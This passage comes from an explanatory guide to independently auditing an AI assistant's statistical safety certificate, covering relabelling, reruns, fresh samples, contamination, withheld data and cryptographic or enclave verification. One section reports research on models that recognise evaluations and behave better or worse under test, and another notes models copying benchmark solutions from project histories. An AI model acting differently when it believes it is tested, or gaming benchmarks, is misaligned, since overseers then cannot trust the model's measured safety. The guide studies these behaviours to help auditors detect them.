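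| Number format and any quantization | Two copies with the same name can give different responses |
| System prompt, filter, scoring model, cut-off, tools, decoding settings and seeds | Together with the model, they define the certified system |
| Engine and version, GPU type and number, and whether deterministic mode was on | They determine whether exact regeneration is possible |
| Provider, access route, and the date and time of each request | The auditor can look for updates or resellers |
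| Full transcripts, including drafts that the filter withheld | The auditor can relabel responses and test which model wrote them |
| Archived environment, for agents | The auditor can repeat the tasks under the original conditions |
| Retention period for each item | The auditor knows how long each check will remain possible |

Two copies of the weights with matching hashes can still produce different text if inference engines run them at different precisions. Converting the files to another format changes the hash, even if the weights stay the same. Outsiders can't hash the files behind a hosted model, so they have to trust the provider's snapshot identifier.

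The developer should keep the evidence for at least as long as the assistant is in use, plus the time customers have to complain about an answer. Transcripts are cheap to store, but keeping a frozen endpoint running ties up expensive GPUs. A developer that has the weights can store them offline with the configuration and restart the endpoint when an auditor asks. A developer that rents a hosted model needs a written commitment from the provider to keep the snapshot available.

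## Carrying out the audit and reading its result

An auditor who has the full release for the fictional assistant should start with the checks that take the least work, because the more laborious ones are hard to interpret without them. For example, if results from a fresh sample don't match the certificate, the auditor needs to know whether the developer counted the original 36 failures correctly. The labor estimates below assume that three people label each response, taking three minutes each.

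| Step | Material needed | Rough cost | Likely causes of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check completeness and hashes | File list, published hashes, registered plan | An hour | Missing records, files edited after the developer committed to them |
| 2. Recompute the published number | Labels, code, expected output | An hour | A miscount, another code version, an undisclosed exclusion |
| 3. Recompute under other defensible choices | Individual votes, exclusions, timeouts | A day | A verdict that depends on one choice |
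| 4. Relabel a random subsample | Response texts, criterion, guidelines | 43 hours of labelling for 286 responses | Labelling errors, a vague criterion |
| 5. Re-score all stored responses | The same, plus any judge and its parsing code | 150 hours by hand, much less with a judge | Faulty parsing, a changed judge, errors too rare for a subsample |
| 6. Rerun the model | Full configuration, model access | 150 hours, plus 1,000 queries | A changed model, misreported settings, hand-picked responses |
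| 7. Draw a fresh sample | Sampling procedure, question log, model access | 300 hours for 2,000 responses | Chance, tuning to the test set, a change in customers' questions |

The completeness check needs no statistics. If the record numbers run to 1,020 and the file holds 1,000 records, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 20. The auditor should also ask about a mismatched hash before accusing anyone, since saving a text file on another operating system can change its line endings and therefore its hash. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in draft findings and putting their objections on record.

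### Recomputing under other choices

After reproducing the 36 failures and the 4.7% bound, the auditor should try other choices that a careful developer could have made. The auditor should list these choices before running any of them, because anyone who tries enough alternatives will find one that fails.

Some failures under an alternative analysis are more serious than others. Hoeffding's 7.5% isn't evidence against the claim, because it is only a looser bound. The 55 failures counted when a single "fail" vote is enough are more serious, and the auditor has to judge whether the written criterion supports the majority rule instead.

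It also helps to report how many labels would have to change to reverse the verdict, which medical researchers call the fragility index. For the assistant it is three out of 1,000, so the natural next step is to check the labels' accuracy.

### How many labels to check

Suppose that 1% of the 964 recorded passes are really failures. That is about 10 responses, and it would raise the count from 36 to 46, well over the limit of 38. If the auditor relabels m of the passes at random, the chance of missing all 10 is roughly

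(1 − m/964)¹⁰

This falls to 5% at about 250 labels. The auditor should also include the 36 recorded failures, because rechecking only the passes could raise the failure count but never lower it. The new labellers should see all 286 items in random order, without the old labels.

Finding no errors in 250 relabeled passes would not be enough to confirm the claim about the assistant. It would make 10 hidden errors unlikely, but three are enough to reverse the verdict, and a subsample of 250 would miss all three about 40% of the time. The auditor would need to relabel about 610 passes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. With such a small margin, it makes more sense to relabel all 1,000 responses. A subsample of 250 suits a claim with a larger margin. If the developer had found 25 failures, it would take 14 hidden ones to reverse the verdict, and the subsample would miss them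 all less than 2% of the time.

The auditor can learn more from the same number of labels by starting where errors are most likely. They could relabel all 19 recorded passes that drew one "fail" vote, plus 231 of the other 945. Each error among the 19 adds one to the estimated error count, while each error among the 231 adds about four, because the sample covers about a quarter of its group. Three errors among the 19 alone would be enough to reverse the verdict.

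The new labellers make mistakes too. If they wrongly fail 1% of good responses, they will produce two or three apparent errors in 250 responses even when the original labels are perfect. Someone should therefore settle each disagreement by applying the written criterion, without knowing which panel gave which label.

### Rerunning the same prompts

A rerun produces new responses that people have to label, but it lets the auditor compare the two runs prompt by prompt, which can detect smaller differences than comparing totals.

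Suppose the rerun gives 50 failures. Of the 36 prompts that failed originally, 28 fail again and 8 now pass, while 22 prompts that passed now fail. If nothing has changed, a prompt with different results is equally likely to have failed in either run, so these 30 prompts should split about evenly. By the exact form of McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. The auditor should therefore suspect a change in the model, the settings or the labelling.

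To check whether the labelling explains the difference, the same panel can label the old and new responses together in random order. If the panel finds about 50 failures in the old responses as well, its standards are stricter than those of the original labellers, and the model may not have changed. This check works equally well for a fresh sample.

### A fresh sample with 50 failures

Now suppose that the auditor draws 1,000 new questions instead and again finds 50 failures. The exact test allows 38, so the claim doesn't recertify. Whether the new sample conflicts with the old one is a separate question, which the auditor can answer by comparing the two failure rates:

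z = (0.050 − 0.036) / √[0.043 × 0.957 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 1.5

Here 0.043 is the failure rate of the two samples combined. If the true rate was the same each time, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in eight, so chance is a reasonable explanation. The 3.6% is itself an estimate from 1,000 responses, so treating it as the known true rate would be a mistake. Doing so would put the probability of 50 or more failures at only 1.4%.

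The comparison also offers little reassurance, because if the true rate had risen from 3.6% to 5%, samples of this size would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. The fresh sample alone gives one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds of 3.9% and 6.3%, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 5% claim.

A better plan would have reduced the one-in-three chance that a 3.6% model fails to recertify. Feng and colleagues call such a failure a type II error, and note that it can keep safe and useful models from being released. Before drawing the sample, the auditor should choose a size that keeps this risk low and specify what each possible count will mean:

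| Fresh responses | Recertified | Inconclusive | Contradicted | Chance that a 3.6% model recertifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 failures or fewer | 39 to 62 | 63 or more | 67% |
| 2,000 | 83 or fewer | 84 to 116 | 117 or more | 91% |

"Contradicted" means that a model within the 5% limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing that many failures or more. The middle column is needed for results like 50 failures, which are neither a pass nor a refutation.

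An auditor who sees 50 failures may want to label another 1,000 responses. This gives the claim a second chance to pass, so the audit plan has to allow for it. One simple design gives each stage half of the permitted error. The claim passes if the first 1,000 responses contain at most 36 failures. Otherwise the auditor labels another 1,000 and passes the claim if the two stages contain at most 80 failures in total. After 50 failures in the first stage, for example, the second could contain no more than 30. A model with a true failure rate of 3.6% would pass 86% of the time, and its audit would need about 1,460 labels on average.

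### Pooling the two samples

If both samples cover the same system, population and labelling standard, the auditor can pool them. Together they contain 86 failures in 2,000 responses, a rate of 4.3% with an upper bound of about 5.1%. At most 83 failures would pass the exact test, so the claim narrowly fails on the pooled data.

Pooling the samples can make the test too easy to pass, because the developer published the first sample only after it passed. If a model fails exactly 5% of the time and got its certificate by luck, it would pass 4.3% of the time on a fresh sample of 1,000, but about 37% of the time on the pooled test, because the lucky first result still counts. The auditor should therefore use only the fresh sample to decide whether the claim replicates. The pooled failure rate is useful as an extra estimate, with a warning that it is probably a little low. This problem doesn't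 arise if the auditor committed to drawing the second sample whatever the first one showed.

### How correct arithmetic can confirm a wrong claim

Recomputing a result doesn't show whether its criterion measures the right thing. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a whole conversation. If the assistant's developer sampled only opening questions, the assistant could answer "Can you disconnect me?" correctly and then give way when the customer insists that a neighbour was told something else. The auditor could reproduce all 36 failures without discovering this problem.

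An audit can also miss a bug if the auditor uses the developer's tools. METR's excessive penalty on steep curves was in the code, so anyone who ran that code would have obtained the published figures. Rewriting the calculation from the method's description would catch many such errors, but not those introduced before the calculation. Suppose a script cuts each response to 500 characters before labellers see it, and dangerous advice tends to come in the last paragraph. Relabelling the shortened responses would confirm the original labels, and a rerun or fresh sample that went through the same script would repeat the error. To detect this, the auditor should compare a few dozen raw logs with what the labellers saw.

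The hardest case to detect is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the assistant's model treats 60% of the certification prompts as a test, and fails on 2% of those and 6% of the others. Its measured failure rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6%

If it treats only 10% of customers' real questions as a test, its failure rate in use is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.6%

Every step of the audit, including the fresh sample, could return a rate near 3.6% as long as the auditor runs the new questions through the same test setup.

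### The evidence on test detection

Recent models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 746, some from safety and capability tests and others from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest closed model from each of three developers scored higher than its predecessors. These results do not show that models recognise tests unprompted or act differently as a result of recognising them.

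The best evidence on behaviour comes from Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respect warnings" and in similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

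The models' success rate varied with what they thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The researchers say the test cases match the real ones only approximately. The models' guesses also weren't assigned at random, so wrong guesses may have been more common on harder cases.

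*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar split for a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. The conference abstract puts the gap at 24 to 46 percentage points. If a certificate reports only how often a model mentioned being tested, an auditor therefore has little idea which way the failure rate is biased. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also argues against a single figure, because it found at least three weakly related traits in open models.

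In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic took this as some evidence that its tests understate misuse in deployment. But it also suggested that wondering whether it is being tested may be one way the model recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would carry over to real use.

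Anthropic judged that the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness appeared modest for Claude Opus 4.8, but more recent figures are harder to dismiss. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the score at which evaluation awareness appears to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a failure rate for the effect.

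An auditor can search the transcripts for statements about being tested and report how common they are, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. The Network also warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no such statements is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. Realistic prompts may not be enough to prevent recognition. OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal a test based on real conversations. For example, a model might recognise the test if an archived tariff lookup still quotes March prices in November.

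For the assistant, the best check is to label a random sample of responses that customers have already received. Those responses didn't come from a test, so the model had no test to detect. The sample needs to be large, because with 1,000 live and 1,000 test responses, a true difference between 5.6% and 3.6% would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time.

### Wording the conclusion

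The auditor's conclusion should claim no more than the completed steps support. These examples use invented results:

| Conclusion | Basis | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Not verifiable | Essential records missing | "The developer did not release the labels, so we could not check the count of 36." |
| Arithmetic confirmed | Steps 1 and 2 | "The released records and code give 36 failures in 1,000 and an upper bound of 4.7%. We took the labels, prompts and model identity on trust." |
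| Analysis checked | Step 3 | "The claim passes under the majority rule. It would fail if one vote were enough." |
| Labels confirmed | Steps 4 and 5 | "Our panel relabelled all 1,000 responses blind and found 37 failures, within the limit of 38." |
| Result reproduced | Step 6 | "A rerun of version 2.1 on the same prompts showed no significant change. We did not test the choice of prompts." |
| Claim replicated on new data | Step 7 | "We found 74 failures in 2,000 newly sampled questions, within the limit of 83 that we set beforehand." |

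If the fresh sample of 1,000 contains 50 failures, the auditor could write: "The arithmetic is correct. The new sample contained 50 failures, which is too many to support the claim (38 or fewer) and too few to contradict it (63 or more). We could not confirm the claim on new data."

An auditor can also reach the last row without the earlier ones. If the developer has lost the original labels but gives access to the model and the question log, a successful fresh sample supports the claim about the assistant. The auditor should then report that the original certificate remains unchecked.

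Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of whole companies. Confirming the arithmetic would not meet even the lowest level, at which auditors query the model and run private tests. Auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations at the second level, which Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate could cost $1 million or more. Checking a single certificate is far cheaper. Labelling a fresh sample of 2,000 would take 300 hours and cost £6,000 at £20 an hour.

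An auditor with only partial access should name each missing item, the step it prevented and the developer's reason for withholding it. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the assistant's developer refused to release 20 attempts that it said had timed out, the auditor could count all 20 as failures. That would make 56 failures in 1,020 attempts, over the limit of 39, and the auditor could write, "The claim passes only if we accept the developer's unexplained exclusions."

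Auditors who search for failures should report what they find separately from the failure rate. The results of such adversarial audits depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes in its account of OpenAI's methods. If an auditor finds, after a week of searching, a question that makes the assistant recommend opening a live fuse box, the developer should fix the fault at once, but the failure rate remains 36 in 1,000.

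## When the data or the model cannot be made public

A developer may have good reasons to withhold part of a release, but these reasons rarely apply to all of it. The fictional assistant's customers would object if the supplier published their questions, but they would have little reason to object to a file of 1,000 record numbers, each marked pass or fail. An auditor needs only that file to recount the 36 failures and recompute the bound. For each reason to withhold, the developer should work out which items it affects and which audit steps would be impossible without them.

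### Reasons for withholding material

The case for secrecy is strongest when the content is hazardous. Suppose a developer certifies that a general-purpose model gives useful help with at most 5% of requests about making weapons. Nobody should publish the list of failures, because it would contain dangerous instructions and the prompts that produce them. But an auditor who suspects that the developer undercounted failures mostly needs the recorded passes, because any missed failures would be among them. Most of those passes would be refusals, which contain little dangerous information. The prompts may still be sensitive, so vetted reviewers should read the passes before the developer releases any.

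Privacy is the main obstacle for the electricity supplier. Removing names may not be enough, because neighbours could recognise a customer from a question that mentions a missed payment, a dialysis machine and a small village. Labellers need privacy too, since their votes and timestamps show how quickly and accurately each one worked. If random codes replace the names of customers and labellers, the auditor can still see which records belong together. Editing the questions is riskier, because small changes in wording can change a response. The developer should therefore remove personal details before the test, so that the released prompts are the ones the assistant answered, and mention the edits in the claim.

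Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry knowledge from one to another. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. These risks are a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, but they don't apply to the labels or the risk code. For a rerun, the auditor can query a frozen endpoint or work on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers, whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would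 create a conflict of interest.

Money and staff time limit deep audits more than they limit the release of records. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards take up the time of staff who may be busy or inexperienced with them. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even the lightest of their four levels of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Publishing the assistant's labels, code and expected output would probably take a day or two if the developer kept good records from the start.

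The developer's lawyers may worry that a list of failures would help a customer sue. If someone is hurt after following advice to open a live fuse box, a file recording six pieces of dangerous advice would suggest that the supplier knew about the problem. But withholding the file may offer little protection, since a court could often order the supplier to produce it. Brundage and colleagues mention legal limits that are harder to avoid, such as privacy law, trade-secret protections and export controls that may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices.

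### How publication spends a test set

A test set is contaminated if a model was trained on its questions or answers. Once the assistant's 1,000 prompts and approved answers are online, they may end up in the training data of later models. Suppose the next version fails on 8% of new questions but has memorised good answers to 60% of the published ones. It would fail on about 32 of the 1,000 and pass the test, which allows 38 failures. That pass would be invalid even though the arithmetic is correct, because the binomial calculation assumes that nobody fitted the system to the test data.

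Publishing the test questions doesn't affect the original certificate, because the developer had already fixed and tested the certified version. But future tests will need new questions. The supplier's customers send new questions every day, so a replacement set takes about 150 hours of labelling. Replacing a benchmark of original problems takes much more work, because experts have to write them.

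Coding benchmarks can quickly become unreliable after they are published. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described it as increasingly contaminated and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro. But models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

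Developers can limit contamination in several ways:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and labels, sealed prompts and responses | The count and the bound | Nobody outside can find wrong labels or unsuitable prompts |
| Rotating sets, with each old set published when a new one replaces it | Everything about the old set | Every round needs new prompts and labels |
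| Delayed release on a fixed date | Everything, after the delay | The system may be out of use by then |
| An independent custodian who holds the set and runs the tests | Whatever the custodian reports | The custodian may make mistakes or have a conflict of interest |

Sealing the prompts keeps them out of public training data, but it doesn't stop the developer from training on them. The developer has the files and a motive to pass the next test, so a sealed set needs either a custodian or a rule that the developer may use it only once.

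Publishing a random 100 of the 1,000 responses would help little, because three wrong labels are enough to reverse the assistant's verdict and a sample that small would probably miss all three.

Rotation looks like the best choice for the assistant. The developer can publish the labels, the code, and hashes of the sealed files immediately, and show the texts to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. When the developer draws the next 1,000 questions, it can publish as many of the old texts as privacy allows.

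### What secrecy can hide

Test sets often contain errors, and outsiders can't find errors in questions they can't read. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one question, Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there, and the solver has to say how many he brought. The answer is recorded as 9 instead of 6.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). People reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 could also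 contain errors.

Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete ones. Lenient tests are the greater danger for a safety certificate because they turn failures into passes. The two reviews also differed most on this problem. The engineers chose lenient tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

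The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If OpenAI's counts are right, that model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original solution, so it can be hard to tell flawed tests from contamination.

Because the tasks were public, outsiders could also check them, which is useful because OpenAI has a commercial interest in how benchmarks rank its models. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the two audits may have counted different things. The post also says that a report to the benchmark's repository got no reply.

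A mostly private test can contain serious errors, as FrontierMath did. It consists of difficult mathematics problems written by experts for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

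Epoch found and fixed these errors without publishing the set, so a benchmark can be corrected while it stays private. But the corrections came about 19 months after Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, and outsiders still can't check most of them because only twelve problems are public. Even if those twelve were a random sample with no errors, more than a fifth of the whole set could still be wrong.

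The custodian also had a conflict of interest. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It has access to all the statements, and to all the solutions except those for a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch can publish results for any model but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a custodian for the assistant's prompts should disclose its funding from the start and withhold the prompts from the developer until the test.

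Errors in a benchmark or its grading can greatly change model scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. The auditors attributed 148 of 152 cases to errors in the benchmark or its grading, and four to the models. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from testing on fewer questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of grading errors alone.

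These benchmarks measure ability, and their error rates may not apply to a set of labelled customer questions. But the assistant's claim has so little margin that even a far lower error rate would matter. Hidden labelling errors therefore seem a greater risk to the claim than contamination, particularly when new questions are easy to obtain.

### Smaller claims for smaller disclosures

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, link the strength of a safety claim to the evidence that others can examine. Their proposal covers claims about frontier models that readers might use to justify decisions such as releasing a model. A claim about electricity bills would fall outside it, but the assistant can still illustrate the three tiers:

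| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the assistant's developer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | "At most 5% of responses fail, with 95% confidence." |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | The same claim, with a statement of what the panel reviewed and any caveats |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | "Our internal test recorded 36 failures in 1,000 responses." |

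A paper can include the last statement as context, but not as evidence that a model is below a risk threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim.

Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, choose a tier for each and justify any tier other than public. They would also state which version they tested, in what environment, with which components, and what uncertainty remains. Reviewers could reject an unjustified tier. In the first year, the conference would need only this inventory and a longer checklist. It would then pilot a panel of five to seven people, who would review at most five papers per cycle at 40 to 60 hours per paper.

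Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that some safety information is too sensitive to release. They say controlled review doesn't require publication, and medical ethics boards already examine confidential data. This reply works well for most material, but not for evidence that even a review panel can't see. They accept that this may happen with live tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. Readers would then get no strong peer-reviewed claim about one of the risks they most want to understand. That is a loss, but a strong claim that nobody outside could check would probably be worse.

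The objection that companies don't need a conference's approval is harder to answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies do submit important work to NeurIPS, because peer review gives it legitimacy. But their rules would apply only to submitted papers, so a developer could publish the same claim in a system card on its own website without choosing a tier. They also address the worry that strict rules would drive companies away, replying that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's inability to satisfy even controlled review, but readers would see that inability only if the company submitted the paper.

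Confidential panels could also leak material or become too close to the companies they review. The proposal limits these risks with access logs, fixed terms and a ban on members reviewing anyone they have published with in the previous five years. These rules seem sensible, but they would shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers. The remaining objection is that a model may behave differently after release, an uncertainty that the scope statement discloses but does not reduce.

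An invented example in the paper suggests that panels would also need firm statistical rules. In the example, a judge model scores responses to 2,400 hazardous prompts. On a sample of 200, the judge disagreed with the majority of human labellers about 8% of the time, and the researchers left this error out of their threshold calculation. The panel lists the omission as a caveat but still calls the claim "adequately supported". That would be far too generous for a claim with a 5% limit, because if most of those disagreements were missed failures, the true failure rate could exceed the limit even if the judge flagged nothing.

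### Which access permits which step

Two frameworks published in January 2026 describe how much access outside evaluators should have. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without specifying it:

- AL1 gives evaluators black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read responses. They also get the system prompt, versions with fewer safeguards, and brief statements about the company's own test results.
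- AL2 adds grey-box access, which includes the probabilities of the model's words and the ability to train it further. Evaluators also learn the sampling settings and how the company ran its tests.
- AL3 adds white-box access to the model's internal computations, with full internal reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues associate these levels with best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They recommend at least 20 business days of access for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. In practice, two outside organisations had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

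Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a company. An AAL-1 audit typically takes weeks, uses black-box access and relies heavily on the company's statements. At AAL-2, auditors spend months examining samples of records and can detect cherry-picked results. AAL-3 gives them access to everything for several years. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

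Neither framework was designed for statistical certificates, so the match with the audit steps is approximate:

| Audit step | Access level | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness and recompute the bound | AL3 | AAL-2, if the auditors select this test |
| Relabel the stored responses | AL3 | AAL-2, if the auditors select this test |
| Rerun the same prompts | AL2 for the settings, AL3 for the prompts | AAL-2 |
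| Test a fresh sample | AL1, plus a source of customers' questions | AAL-1, plus a source of customers' questions |
| Look for unpublished tests of the same claim | AL3 | AAL-2 for careless omissions, AAL-3 for most deliberate ones |

Recomputation takes the least work of any step but requires the highest access level. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, where outside evaluators mainly run their own experiments and the company's transcripts may contain hazardous details. A developer can avoid this problem by releasing the labels and code separately from the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, since a company can give more access of one type than another.

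An auditor with black-box access could still draw a fresh sample, which is the strongest test, if the supplier provided its question log. A supplier that refuses to share weights therefore has no reason to refuse replication.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography can show that a hidden model produced a given set of outputs. The main demonstration is by South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which others can check without seeing its secret inputs. Here the secret input is the model's weights:

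1. The developer converts the model into a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. The developer runs the test in the usual way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, the developer computes a proof that weights with that hash produce it from the given input.
4. Anyone can verify the proofs and recompute the score. With an additional proof, the developer can publish the score alone and keep the individual outputs private.

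A customer could later ask for proof that a particular answer came from the same model. Auditors could request this proof for a random sample of answers to check for substituted models. If the supplier secretly sent 10% of questions to a cheaper model, a sample of 29 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that model.

The method is still impractical for large language models. South and colleagues demonstrated it on image classifiers and other small models, including nanoGPT, a language model designed to replicate GPT-2. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the full set of proofs took up less than 100 megabytes. But a language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. If the assistant's 1,000 responses averaged 200 tokens each, the test would require 200,000 proofs of a much larger computation. The proofs can be generated in parallel and after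 the test, which reduces the waiting time but not the total work. The design also keeps the weights private but not the prompts, so it wouldn't protect a sealed test set.

### Running the test on trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test data to the developer:

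1. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a record of what is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted prompts and scoring code.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall score in a public log, with hashes of the model, code and data.
4. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, the software checks its hash against the log and returns a signed link between the response and the audited model.

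The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper's introduction gives the overhead relative to a GPU as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside the enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU.

This overhead would hardly matter for the assistant's test. At the measured speed, 200,000 tokens would take about 30 hours and cost around $12, far less than the labelling. It would matter much more if every customer's question had to go through an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold with GPUs that support enclaves, but haven't measured this.

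Model size is the more serious limit. Their enclave could hold only a compressed model, and GPU enclaves didn't yet support models spread over several GPUs. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two fail equally often. On one benchmark, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on a GPU, although other settings also differed. A certificate for the compressed model therefore wouldn't cover the original. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPUs that involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it has so far used only small systems that weren't in production.

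Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found attacks on several enclave designs. Repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a result harder to fake, but it would also give thieves more chances to steal the weights or the test data, because they would only need to break one enclave.

The design by Schnabl and colleagues releases only an overall score, so a program, rather than human labellers, has to score the responses inside the enclave. If the assistant's developer used a judge there, the auditor would still need the judge's error table. Alternatively, the enclave could sign the responses and release them to human labellers, but the test set would then no longer be secret from the labellers.

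### Public replay

With public replay, anyone can rerun a recorded test and compare the new text with the original. The developer publishes a hash of the exact model and records every prompt, response, setting and random seed. If the weights are open, outsiders with the same type of hardware can regenerate the responses in deterministic mode, with the slowdown that Gond and colleagues measured.

For a closed model, the developer could give a sealed copy to a custodian and commit to a release date or condition, such as the point when public models have become at least as capable in every risky area. Once the model was released, outsiders could check the old hash and transcripts against it. Until then, they would have to trust the custodian, and the result might come too late for anyone who had relied on the certificate. The release condition also needs care, because a developer could argue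 for years that its old model was still too dangerous to publish.

All three methods can show that a particular model gave particular responses. If the assistant's developer had tested only questions from the help desk's list, a cryptographic proof or a signed enclave report would confirm the count of 36 failures just as reliably. It would also confirm a count based on bad labels. The auditor therefore still needs the sampling records and someone qualified to read the responses, even if the public never sees the records or the responses.

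## What standards and laws require, and what developers release

Suppose the fictional assistant's developer publishes only its count of 36 failures and its upper bound of 4.7%. To check further, an auditor needs item-level data: a record for each of the 1,000 responses, with at least its label. None of the standards below entitles an independent auditor to this data. The European Commission can demand documents from companies that build general-purpose models, but an auditor can't.

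### Five standards and the four parts of a release

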